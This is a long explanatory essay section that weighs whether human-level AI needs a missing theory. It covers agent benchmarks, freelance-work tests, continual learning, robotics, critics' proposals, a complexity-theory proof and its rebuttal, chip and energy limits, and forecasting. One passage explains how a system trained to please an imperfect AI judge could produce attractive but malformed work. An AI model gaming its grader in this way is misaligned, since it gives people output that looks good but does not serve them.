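*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, introduces a test of 108 long computer tasks. In one, the agent files an expense claim through an outdated website. To do this, it must follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, react to a message that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

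Each task has an average of 27 checkpoints, which allows two kinds of score. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that explore new environments to improve themselves, writes them out. If sᵢ is the share of the credit that an agent earns on task i, and there are N tasks:

partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

In June 2026 the best agent, using Claude Opus 4.8, scored 54.8 per cent with partial credit but completed only 20.6 per cent of the tasks. It earned an average of 43 per cent of the credit on the tasks it didn't complete ((54.8 − 20.6)/0.794), but a partly completed expense claim, for example, may be useless. The same model scored 83.5 per cent on a version of the original OSWorld test, whose tasks each take a person about two minutes.

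The agents tested in *OSWorld 2.0* had little trouble with clicking or writing code, but they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. The paper concludes that progress depends more on better memory and self-correction than on larger models or longer budgets.

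Scores have risen quickly since then. OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*, a table of published scores, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9 per cent partial and 41.7 per cent full completion. Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading, so its result isn't directly comparable. The company Simular reports 73.0 per cent partial and 28.25 per cent full completion for an agent that combines neural networks with symbolic methods.

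The companies measured all these scores themselves. If the scores are roughly right, new models and better software around them have reduced the failures without any advance in theory. Scores for full completion are still well below those for partial credit. *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) describes a separate test from late November, across six kinds of device and platform, which again found significant gaps between agents and people on long tasks.

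### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index is closer to what employers care about. It has 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the average project represents about 25 hours of professional work worth nearly $600. Human judges compare each result with the one a paid professional delivered, and the AI succeeds if its work is at least as good.

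When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, the best agent succeeded on six projects, or 2.5 per cent. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on about 38, or 15.8 per cent.

The testers used newer models, let them operate ordinary graphical software, and gave them up to 24 hours per project. They also added a second agent to criticise the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. Because these changes were made together, their effects are hard to separate, but Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same setup. Although Fable's budget was $150 per project rather than $50, this was partly because it costs more to run, so the better model probably accounts for much of the difference.

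About five projects in six still fail. Fable 5 designed a ring that looked good at first, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

The length of a job did not predict failure. Agents finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. METR's time horizons, which fit software tasks well, therefore don't carry over to this work. Even a much higher score would not mean that AI could replace freelancers entirely. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas much of a real job is finding out what needs doing.

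### Learning from little, and learning on the job

Once trained, LLMs can learn some things from a few examples. A model that sees three examples of an invented notation in a prompt can often continue it correctly, and Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games as it played. But training such a model takes far more text than any child hears. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, while a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13.

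Since 2023 researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train the best language model on 100 million words or fewer. The best entries have done surprisingly well on grammar tests compared with models trained on far more text. Researchers achieved this by changing the network and the training procedure, and they found these changes by experiment. But these models contain much less knowledge about the world than large models do, and nobody has built a leading general-purpose model from as few words as a child hears.

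Learning after deployment is a clearer weakness. Developers normally fix a model's parameters before releasing it, so a model that spends a month helping an accountant has the same parameters at the end. It can keep notes, but keeping good notes is not the same as becoming more skilled. In an Epoch AI experiment cited by Kirgis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not get better at a complex board game over 30 plays, even though they could write down what they had learned.

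Continued training, the obvious remedy, tends to overwrite old knowledge, as researchers have known since the 1980s. A network can also gradually lose its ability to learn. In 2023 Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of image apart. It reached 89 per cent accuracy on an early task but only 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no intermediate layers.

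They also found a way to keep the network learning. Their program continually looked for units that contributed little and reset a very small fraction of them to random values. The experiment was tiny by the standards of LLMs, and it doesn't establish that the same method would let a large model learn a profession. But the researchers diagnosed the problem by measuring a network and solved it, at that scale, by changing the training method.

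### Physical tasks

Much of what people find easy is hard for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He explained, in a passage Mitchell quotes, that perception and movement had evolved over a very long time, so we don't notice how much work our brains do.

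Mitchell opens with self-driving cars, which several companies had promised for 2020. Waymo has since put driverless taxis into ordinary service in several American cities by combining trained networks with detailed maps, several kinds of sensor and years of test driving. Self-driving cars have improved a great deal, but it took a long effort on that one task.

The systems are further behind at household work. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, simulated robots attempted 50 long chores, and the winning system earned 26 per cent of the available credit. Its developers started from a model trained on data from many robots and changed how it learned and acted.

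Robots may lag because they lack the right kind of data. A commenter on *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”* suggests that a body matters because it allows experiments. A robot can push a block, leave an identical block alone, and compare the results. Video seldom offers such a clean comparison. If missing data is the reason, developers wouldn't need a theory of intelligence to close the gap, because they could collect it with more robots or better simulations. Trials with physical robots would be slower and more expensive than trials in software.

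### What the critics ask for

Several of the best-known critics of LLMs are themselves trying to build something better, or say what should replace them.

| Critic | What LLMs lack, in the critic's view | What the critic asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | A model of the physical world | A new method |
| Richard Sutton | Goals, and learning from their own experience | A new method |
| Gary Marcus | Reliable reasoning with explicit symbols | A new method, with ideas from psychology |
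| François Chollet | Efficient learning of new skills | A new method, guided by a definition |
| Melanie Mitchell | Common sense and abstract concepts | A science of intelligence |
| David Deutsch | The ability to create explanations | A theory of intelligence |

LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says that scaling up LLMs will not produce human-level AI. One of his arguments is about errors that accumulate. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking an answer irrecoverably off course. The chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is then:

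(1 − e)ⁿ

If the error rate per token, e, is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never does. The formula would hold if models never recovered from a mistake, but they now often notice mistakes and correct them. Otherwise they couldn't produce valid proofs after writing millions of tokens. Self-correction was weak in the first results from *OSWorld 2.0*, which suggests that LeCun had identified a real problem, though not an insurmountable one.

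His alternative is to train a network to predict what will happen in the world without predicting every detail. Let x be what a robot's camera shows now, a an action, and y what the camera shows afterwards. One network, E, turns each image into a list of numbers, and another, P, predicts the later list from the earlier one and the action. Training reduces the difference:

error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖

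The system can then ignore things it could never predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. The training needs a safeguard, because E could otherwise bring the error to zero by giving every image the same numbers. In 2025 Meta trained such a system, V-JEPA 2, on over a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot data. It could plan the movements of robot arms in laboratories it had not seen, and it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects successfully about 65 to 80 per cent of the time. LeCun and his colleagues test his view of how minds work by training networks and measuring the results.

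Sutton objects instead that LLMs only imitate people and have no goal in the world. He thinks that understanding a squirrel's mind would take us most of the way to understanding a human one. In the 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, he and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, call for agents that learn continually from the consequences of their actions. Developers already go some way towards this by training models on the results of the models' own attempts at mathematics and programming. But the training generally stops when they release the model, and people usually supply the problems.

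Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. He also thinks that some basic concepts, such as space, time and causation, may have to be built in. In 2025 he argued that models had improved partly by adopting his approach, since they increasingly write and run programs as they reason. This is a fair point, because programs are made of explicit symbols. But developers added the ability to run programs because it worked, and they kept the large neural network as the main part of the system.

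Chollet wants to combine neural networks with program search, and co-founded the company Ndea in 2025 to do it. Suppose a puzzle's solution is a ten-step program, with 100 possible instructions at each step. There are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, such programs. If a trained network could narrow each step to five plausible instructions, there would be only 5¹⁰, or about ten million, and a computer could test them all. Chollet has a definition of intelligence to aim at, but he does not claim that he can derive the machine's design from it.

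All four may be right that LLMs lack something important, but they still expect researchers to find it by building systems and testing them. If that expectation is correct, AGI is more like steam engines and aeroplanes, which people developed largely by building and testing, than like the starship. It could still take a long time. Nobody knows how many new methods AGI needs, and although researchers worked out how to train LLMs to reason within a few years, they have been working on continual learning since the 1980s.

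### The AAAI survey

Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence as evidence that AI research is at a dead end. AAAI (2025) published it in March 2025 with a report on the future of AI research. Of those who answered, 76 per cent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

Of the 475 participants, about 67 per cent were academics and 19 per cent worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Fifty-three per cent were in North America, according to The Decoder. University researchers can seldom afford the largest training runs, so they may be less inclined to believe in them, while people at AI companies have money and careers that depend on scaling. The sample reflects academic opinion more than the opinion of the whole field.

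The survey's wording is also broader and vaguer than many reports of it imply. "Current AI approaches" covers more than LLMs, but it is unclear whether it includes changes such as training models on checkable answers. Respondents should have answered "unlikely" whether they expected AGI to take five years and one new idea or a century and a complete theory of the mind. The survey is therefore good evidence that most of these researchers doubted that current approaches would be enough, but it provides no evidence that they thought a theory had to come first. They also answered before the progress of late 2025 and 2026, which may have changed some minds in either direction.

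Landymore's article on the survey, *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, has a headline about a dead end. It quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thinks the huge investments in scaling were misplaced and complains that developers made no comparable effort to understand what was going on. This is closer to a demand for theory, but someone can want more understanding, for safety or to avoid waste, without thinking that AGI is impossible until we have it.

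### Could one of these failures need a theory?

Mitchell does ask for a theory. She thinks AI has to move from a kind of alchemy to a scientific understanding of intelligence, partly because researchers can't otherwise tell whether they are making progress. A "reading comprehension" test, for example, may measure only a narrow skill, and a network may pass it by exploiting accidental patterns in the questions. But her essay also quotes the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who compared AI with alchemy in 1977 and thought that the alchemists' practical experience had supplied the data for a theory of chemistry. His view gives a reason to doubt that the theory has to come first.

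Her worry about measurement leads to the best argument that something needs a theory. Trial and error can replace theory only where there is a way to tell better attempts from worse ones. A computer can do this for much of mathematics and programming. Open-ended research requires judgement about which question is worth asking, when a negative result means something and when to abandon an approach. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues made these judgements badly, and no program can reliably score them.

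Suppose a developer tried to train this judgement the way models learn mathematics, with 16 attempts at each problem. If each attempt cost $3,000, 10,000 problems would cost $480 million, which a large company could pay. But experts would have to review 160,000 papers. At two days each, that is 320,000 days, or about 1,400 years of full-time work, and these experts are already in short supply. As in mathematics, the model would also learn nothing from a problem if all 16 attempts were equally bad.

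Good enough AI judges could replace the experts. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge that inspected the work much as a client would. The testers set its threshold so that its verdicts matched those of human judges on earlier models, then used it on two newer ones.

| Model | Success according to people (per cent) | Success according to the AI judge (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
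| GPT-5.5 | 6.25 | 17.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33 | 18.8 |

The judge became less accurate as the work became more convincing. A developer who trained a system to score well with this judge might get more attractive pictures with malformed models behind them. To avoid this, someone would need to define good work in a form that a machine could apply and that the system being trained could not easily exploit. For research, such a definition would be a substantial part of a theory of intelligence. The sceptic could then argue that training has succeeded wherever people could already define success, and will stall where they can't.

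This is a serious argument, but there are good replies to it. Training requires knowing which attempts are better, not exactly how good they are, and the AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking. That isn't quite enough, because training involves choosing between attempts by the same model, which is harder than telling a strong model from a weak one. The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues also found many of the right faults. However, both papers were bad, so the study doesn't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one. Researchers could test this quite cheaply by giving such reviewers a mixture of strong and weak unpublished papers.

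People also acquire research judgement without a theory of it. A doctoral student may learn it from a few projects, a supervisor's comments and a lot of reading. So it can be learned from limited feedback, and developers might discover by experiment how to teach it to models, perhaps by training them on the drafts, reviews and abandoned projects of human researchers.

The evidence shows that judgement is hard to train with current methods, but it falls well short of showing that judgement needs a theory we don't have. The sceptic's case would become much stronger if several more generations of models kept improving on everything a computer can check while experts kept rejecting their open-ended research for the same reasons.

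## Could mathematics or physics put human-level AI out of reach?

If either of two arguments held, general intelligence would face a measurable barrier, as the starship does, and sceptics would no longer have to rely on the absence of a theory. One argument is a theorem about how hard it is to learn human behaviour from examples, and the other is about how much computation chips can deliver.

### A theorem about learning

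Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that there is a mathematical barrier to human-level AI. According to the abstract, creating systems with human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and any AI built in the short run is at best a decoy. They object to treating computer models as minds, but want to use them to help explain the mind.

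They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw examples of human behaviour from a source D. Each example pairs a situation s with what a person did in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than K bits, that satisfies:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

- B is the set of all possible behaviours.
- Bₛ is the set of behaviours that would count as human-like in situation s.
- n is the length of the situation's description in bits.
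- ε(n) is the margin over random guessing, which may be as small as 1/n^d for some fixed d.

This requirement is very weak. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten of them are human-like, so a random guess succeeds 1 per cent of the time. If n is 100 and d is 2, the program would pass with a success rate of 1.01 per cent. Ingenia's method is also allowed to fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too quickly as n grows.

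A problem is intractable if no method solves every case of it in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, n. When n is 100, n² is 10,000, but 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. A machine performing 10¹⁷ steps a second would need 400,000 years to complete 2ⁿ steps.

The proof is a reduction, which shows that a fast solution to one problem would also solve another that is already known to be hard. The hard problem here is called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, and guarantees that one of two things is true:

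1. Some efficient program of at most k bits always predicts y from x.
2. No program of at most k bits does noticeably better than a coin toss.

The task is to decide which case we are in. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, we could treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour, and run her method on the pairs. In the first case, it would eventually find a program that beats chance, and we could confirm this on fresh pairs. If the program is right 51 per cent of the time, 100,000 pairs are plenty, because luck would typically move the result by only about 0.16 percentage points. In the second case, no such program exists, so every attempt would fail the test. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is supposed to be impossible, so she can't have such a method.

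Like most results of this kind, the proof assumes that no fast (polynomial-time) general method exists for the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. This is widely believed but unproved. OpenAI's claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis wouldn't affect the assumption, because a method can be faster than exponential time and still slower than polynomial time.

### Where the proof goes wrong

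In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found that van Rooij and colleagues change the meaning of D partway through their argument. When they introduce the problem, D produces examples of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any source of examples that a fast program could generate. The reduction works only with this broader meaning, because the pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance may have nothing to do with people.

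The theorem shows that no method can quickly learn every pattern that a short program could produce. As Guerzhoy points out, computer scientists have known something like this since the 1980s. For instance, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that a learner gains practically nothing from examples of inputs and outputs. A method that learned human behaviour perfectly might fail completely on such data, but that failure wouldn't matter for human-level AI.

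He also shows that the proof would rule out tasks machines can already learn. Nothing in its mathematics is specific to human behaviour, so we could replace "human behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection, and conclude that nobody can train a network to recognise them, although researchers did so in 2012. The proof would also imply that a machine can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones, which only requires finding a threshold for average brightness.

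Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty, because they give Ingenia ideal conditions. Guerzhoy replies that they made her task easier in some ways but may have made it much harder by requiring her to cope with arbitrary data.

Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour does contain unlearnable patterns, because people can use pen and paper to carry out complicated algorithms, including ones that encrypt messages. But it isn't obvious that people can execute every algorithm, and if the training data include their working, the patterns become much easier to learn. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, the problem is certainly impossible, but this isn't a limit specific to AI, since a person without the key couldn't predict the encrypted message either.

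A repaired proof would also need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would then have to show that no learning method has built-in assumptions that suit that behaviour, as the assumptions built into image networks suit photographs. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has ruled out a suitable method for general intelligence, not that one exists.

Van Rooij and Guest have continued to cite the theorem, but seem not to have published a reply to him. The closest thing to a reply is a qualification in how they state the theorem. Neerlandistiek (2024) reports a talk in which van Rooij said that learning a model of human cognition is hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That version is much easier to defend, but engineers make such assumptions whenever they choose a network's architecture.

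Children also learn within a few years to behave like the people around them, presumably because evolution gave them brains suited to the task. The theorem leaves out this kind of help. Giving a machine the same help might be very difficult, but the theorem doesn't measure that difficulty.

### Hard problems with good enough answers

The writer Gwern Branwen argues more generally in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that complexity theorists usually prove results about finding the exact best answer in the worst case, while an intelligent agent can normally manage with a good answer to the cases it meets.

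Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is a good example. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible round trips, and a machine checking 10¹⁷ a second could try them all in under a second. With 30 cities it would need over a million years. Yet researchers have found the exact best route through 85,900 cities, using methods that rule out enormous numbers of routes without checking each one. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the best possible, a difference too small to matter to a delivery company.

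Gwern is mainly answering people who think complexity will stop AI from far surpassing us. The novelist and technologist Ramez Naam, for example, supposes that the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. A machine twice as intelligent as its makers could then do twice the design work in the same time, but the mind it produced would be only √2 (about 1.41) times as intelligent as the makers, or about 70 per cent as intelligent as the machine. This argument starts from a machine that is already more intelligent than people, so it can't show that such a machine is impossible.

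### Dettmers on the limits of chips

The physical argument is harder to dismiss. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, is an expert on running large networks efficiently. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025), he complains that people treat computation as an abstract idea when it is a physical process that uses resources.

The main physical limit is moving data. A chip has to move numbers from its memory to the circuits that do arithmetic. As transistors shrink, arithmetic becomes more efficient much faster than data movement does, and memory now takes up nearly all the area of a chip. Dettmers thinks engineers could easily make a chip with vastly more arithmetic power, but it would sit idle waiting for data.

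Suppose a network has 100 billion parameters of one byte each, and runs on a chip that reads 5 terabytes a second and performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. To produce one token, the chip reads every parameter, which takes 20 milliseconds, and does about 2 × 10¹¹ operations, which take 0.2 milliseconds. Its arithmetic units are therefore idle about 99 per cent of the time. A company can avoid most of this waste by serving about a hundred users at once, because the chip can then read each parameter once and use it for all of them. This is why Dettmers says that large models are cheap to run only for companies with many customers.

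He also argues that chips have nearly stopped improving. By his account, their performance per dollar reached its limit around 2018, and the gains since then came from features that engineers can add only once. One was to store numbers in fewer bits. Each step from 32 bits to 16, 8 and then 4 halves the data to move, but 4 bits leaves little room for further halving. He expects that engineers will run out of ways to improve the connections between chips in 2026 or 2027.

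He also says that steady progress takes exponentially more resources. Better chips used to offset the rising cost, and if they no longer do, developers have to pay it themselves. In December 2025 he estimated that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

Dettmers claims more in his title than this argument supports. He counts a machine as AGI only if it can do physical work too, and his objection to household robots is economic. He doubts they will be worth their price, since emptying a dishwasher takes him two minutes. A month later he wrote that agents should produce more than 90 per cent of code and text. He added that if agents could do everything, people would still have to choose the tasks, because there would never be enough chips to do everything at once.

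### How much room is left

Dan Fu of the University of California, San Diego, and the computing company Together AI replied within days, and Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Developers use only about 20 per cent of their chips' theoretical speed in training, and often less than 10 per cent when running a finished model. Training with 4-bit numbers would also help. The models in use in 2025 had also been trained on older chips than the ones companies were then installing.

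His training figure is easy to check for DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 2.66 million chip-hours. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3.4 × 10¹⁴ a second for each chip. The chips can do nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ a second with 8-bit numbers, so training ran at about 17 per cent of that speed. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by DeepSeek's engineers, recommends that chip makers improve the hardware by making low-precision arithmetic more precise and communication between chips faster.

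Fu's headroom is real, but better use of chips can gain at most a factor of five in training, because nobody can use more than 100 per cent of a chip. Some idle time also has nothing to do with software. Palazzolo explains in *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs* that researchers use many chips in a burst, then leave them less busy while they study results and decide what to try next. A more realistic gain would be a doubling from better use and another from 4-bit numbers. Together these would give four times the computation, which by Kaplan's scaling law lowers a model's error by about 7 per cent.

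When the two men debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu added that AI agents could already help write the low-level programs that run on chips, which he considers some of the hardest programming. If so, the models can help recover some of the wasted capacity.

Chips kept improving after 2018, contrary to Dettmers's claim. Nvidia's best chip of 2017 did 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 300 watts, and its 2022 successor does about 990 trillion on 700 watts, or 3.4 times as many per joule. The newer chip costs roughly three times as much, so performance per dollar rose about 2.6-fold. But Dettmers is right that progress is modest. IFP, a think tank in Washington, estimates that Nvidia's advanced Hopper chips offer about 70 per cent of the training performance per dollar of the next generation, Blackwell. That means one generation improved performance per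 dollar by only about 43 per cent, or roughly 20 per cent a year.

This makes rapid scaling expensive. In the figures Alexander cites, computation for the largest models grew 3.6-fold a year. If chips provide a factor of 1.2, spending has to triple each year to sustain that growth. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4 cost about half a billion dollars to train in 2025. If that cost tripled every year, it would reach about $120 billion in 2030 and over $1 trillion in 2032, close to 1 per cent of the world economy for a single model. Scaling at this rate probably has to end by the early 2030s, slightly later than Dettmers expected.

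Data centre capacity was still growing fast in late 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centres, expected 50 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027 and reported 60 gigawatts under construction. It was less confident about 2028, mainly because of a freeze on permits in Texas. The firm's founder, Dylan Patel, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected a serious memory shortage, and thought that by 2030 the main constraint would be ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. He didn't expect electricity in the United States to be a problem. Permits, memory and chip-printing machines limit how fast companies can build.

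Dettmers also paid too little attention to cheaper methods. The day after his essay appeared, ARC Prize reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 for about $12 a puzzle. A year earlier, OpenAI's o3 had needed an estimated $4,500 a puzzle to score 88 per cent. Better chips can explain very little of this 390-fold fall in cost. This case is extreme because o3 was an experimental version and many developers were working on the same test. But even the threefold yearly gain from better methods in Alexander's figures is much larger than the gain from chips.

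Dettmers thought in late 2025 that progress might be reaching a plateau. The 2026 results in mathematics and on unfamiliar games are strong evidence against that, but the one or two years he gave for scaling have not yet passed.

### The cost of repeating the last expansion

Toby Ord argued more specifically in 2025 that reinforcement learning was cheap to expand at first because it was a small part of the total cost of training. Suppose a developer spends 100 units on predicting text and 1 on reinforcement learning. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110. Once the two parts cost 100 each, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 200 to 1,100.

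Ord estimated from OpenAI's published graphs that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to get the same gain as letting a model think 100 times as long. He concluded that an improvement comparable to a new generation of GPT would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

Grok 4 gives an idea of what that would mean. Epoch AI estimated that its training used about 300 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and xAI indicated that roughly half the computation went on reinforcement learning, which suggests about 150 gigawatt-hours for that part. A million times as much would be 150,000 terawatt-hours, about five times the electricity the world generates in a year. To use that much in one year, data centres would need about 17,000 gigawatts, roughly 340 times the capacity SemiAnalysis expected for 2027. At 2025 prices, the training would cost about $250 trillion, twice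 the world's annual output.

If Ord's estimate is right, nobody will repeat that expansion just by paying for more of the same. But he relied on a few graphs from one company's early reasoning models. Models improved a great deal in 2026 even though nobody increased reinforcement learning anywhere near a millionfold, so developers must have found better ways to use it or other ways to improve the models.

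### The brain's power supply

Everyone in this debate accepts that AI progress has limits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* predicts that software, chip technology and chip production will all eventually reach their limits, and says progress could slow long before then. But a limit would support the comparison with the starship only if it lay below human level.

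Dettmers argued that physics does put human-level AI out of reach, in a forum post written as tim_dettmers while he was still a doctoral student. He claimed that the brain packs in far more computation than any conventional computer we will ever design, at about 20 watts, and that silicon with the same density would overheat. This may well be true, but a data centre can spread its chips over a much larger space than a brain occupies. Spreading them out needn't make the machine slower than a brain. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second and take over a millisecond to cross the head. In that time, light in a glass fibre covers some 300 kilometres.

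The power a machine would need depends on how much computation the brain does. The table assumes that chips perform 10¹² operations per joule, as today's do, and that electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Real systems would need several times more power because they use their chips inefficiently.

| Estimate of the brain's rate (operations per second) | Power needed | Electricity per hour |
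|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵, used by Cotra | 1 kilowatt | 10 cents |
| 10¹⁷, from counting connections and signals | 100 kilowatts | $10 |
| 10²¹, from a 2015 blog post by Dettmers | 1 gigawatt | $100,000 |

On the first two estimates, electricity is no obstacle to running a human-level mind, even if chips never improve again. On Dettmers's estimate, one would be possible but useless for most work. But his figure includes a lot of detail about what happens inside neurons, and intellectual work doesn't seem to need that much detail. OpenAI's system wrote 130 billion tokens to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. The company hasn't published the model's size, but if each token took 10¹² operations, the total was 1.3 × 10²³. A brain working at Dettmers's 10²¹ operations per second would do that many in about two minutes.

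Dettmers gives human biology as another example of a physical limit, arguing that our brains can't get any bigger because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to supply both her own brain and her baby's. If he is right, that explains why evolution didn't make our brains bigger, but engineers don't face the same constraint. The 50 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects in 2027 would power 2.5 billion brains.

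Physical limits could matter for training. Scaling up from Grok 4 gives a rough idea of how much computation different amounts of electricity could power at 2025 efficiency.

| Electricity | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Grok 4's training | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| A year of the 50 gigawatts expected in 2027 | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| A year of the whole world's generation | 5 × 10³¹ |

Cotra's lowest estimate of the computation needed to train transformative AI is 10²⁸ FLOP, which would take less than 2 per cent of the 2027 capacity for a year. Training a brain-sized network that gets feedback within minutes would take 10³¹ FLOP and a fifth of the world's electricity for a year. If the feedback takes hours or days, training would take 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP and the world's electricity for 600 years. That much electricity is about a fifth of the energy in the starship's fuel, so on this estimate present methods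 would face a barrier comparable to the starship's.

Better methods could remove it, though. If they kept cutting the computation needed by a factor of three each year, six years of progress would reduce the 600 years to less than one. Nobody knows whether methods will keep improving for that long, and progress might slow if developers can no longer afford larger experiments.

The brain shows that physics allows a mind to be taught with far less energy than Grok 4's training used. At 20 watts, a person's brain uses about 5,600 kilowatt-hours in its first 32 years, roughly the electricity two British households use in a year. Grok 4's training used over 50,000 times as much. The brain's figure leaves out evolution's search for its design. The energy needed to train a machine depends on the method, unlike the starship's kinetic energy, which no new method can reduce.

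## What follows for forecasts and for catastrophic risk?

Nobody can measure how far away AGI is, so it could be near or far. This uncertainty is not evidence that AGI is very far away, although the starship comparison can make it seem so.

Even the people closest to an invention have badly misjudged how long it would take. In 1901, after a disappointing season with the glider, Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in atoms was talking moonshine. The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A reactor was running in Chicago nine years later. These cases show that not knowing how to build something is weak evidence about how long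 it will take. They don't show that AGI is near, since other inventions took far longer than their pioneers expected.

A forecaster who takes this ignorance seriously should spread her probability widely. Suppose she thinks AGI will take between 1 and 1,000 years and considers each factor of ten equally likely. The chance that it arrives within t years is then:

P(t) = log₁₀(t) / 3

She gives a third of her probability to the first 10 years, a third to the next 90 and a third to the 900 after that. Her median is 32 years and her average is 145. Suppose a second forecaster has the same median but is sure that AGI will take between 25 and 40 years, so he gives no chance to the first 10. The first forecaster knows less than he does, so she has to take both early and late arrival more seriously.

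The result depends on the range. If she allowed for up to a million years, the chance of AGI within ten years would fall to one in six. Continued failure would also lengthen her forecast. If ten years pass without AGI, her remaining range runs from 10 to 1,000 years, and her median moves from year 32 to year 100. A sceptic can therefore fairly cite the failed attempts since the 1950s. But someone who puts the chance of AGI in the next decade close to zero needs positive evidence that AGI is far away.

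### Dating space travel from the size of ships

The opposite inference starts from steady progress: AI systems keep improving, so we can extend the line until it reaches human level. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander illustrates the danger with an imaginary Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. The Moon travels through space, so the scientist assumes that a spaceship must be as big as the Moon, which he thinks is about 350 km across (a tenth of the true figure). The largest ships had grown from 100 metres in about 1843 to 200 metres in 1858, when the *Great Eastern* appeared. Since she was unusually large, he allows 18 years for each further doubling instead of 15:

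350,000 / 200 = 1,750, or about 10.8 doublings

1858 + 10.8 × 18 ≈ 2052

This is also Cotra's median date for transformative AI, and Alexander admits he adjusted the numbers to get it. The first spacecraft, Sputnik, reached orbit in 1957 and was 58 centimetres across. On the scientist's trend, ships would have been 9 km long by then.

The scientist went wrong by tracking a quantity that was easy to measure, when space travel depended on learning how to build rockets. His forecast was 95 years too late. When an idea is missing, a forecast based on a trend can be too late or too early, because the idea may arrive long before or long after the trend reaches its target.

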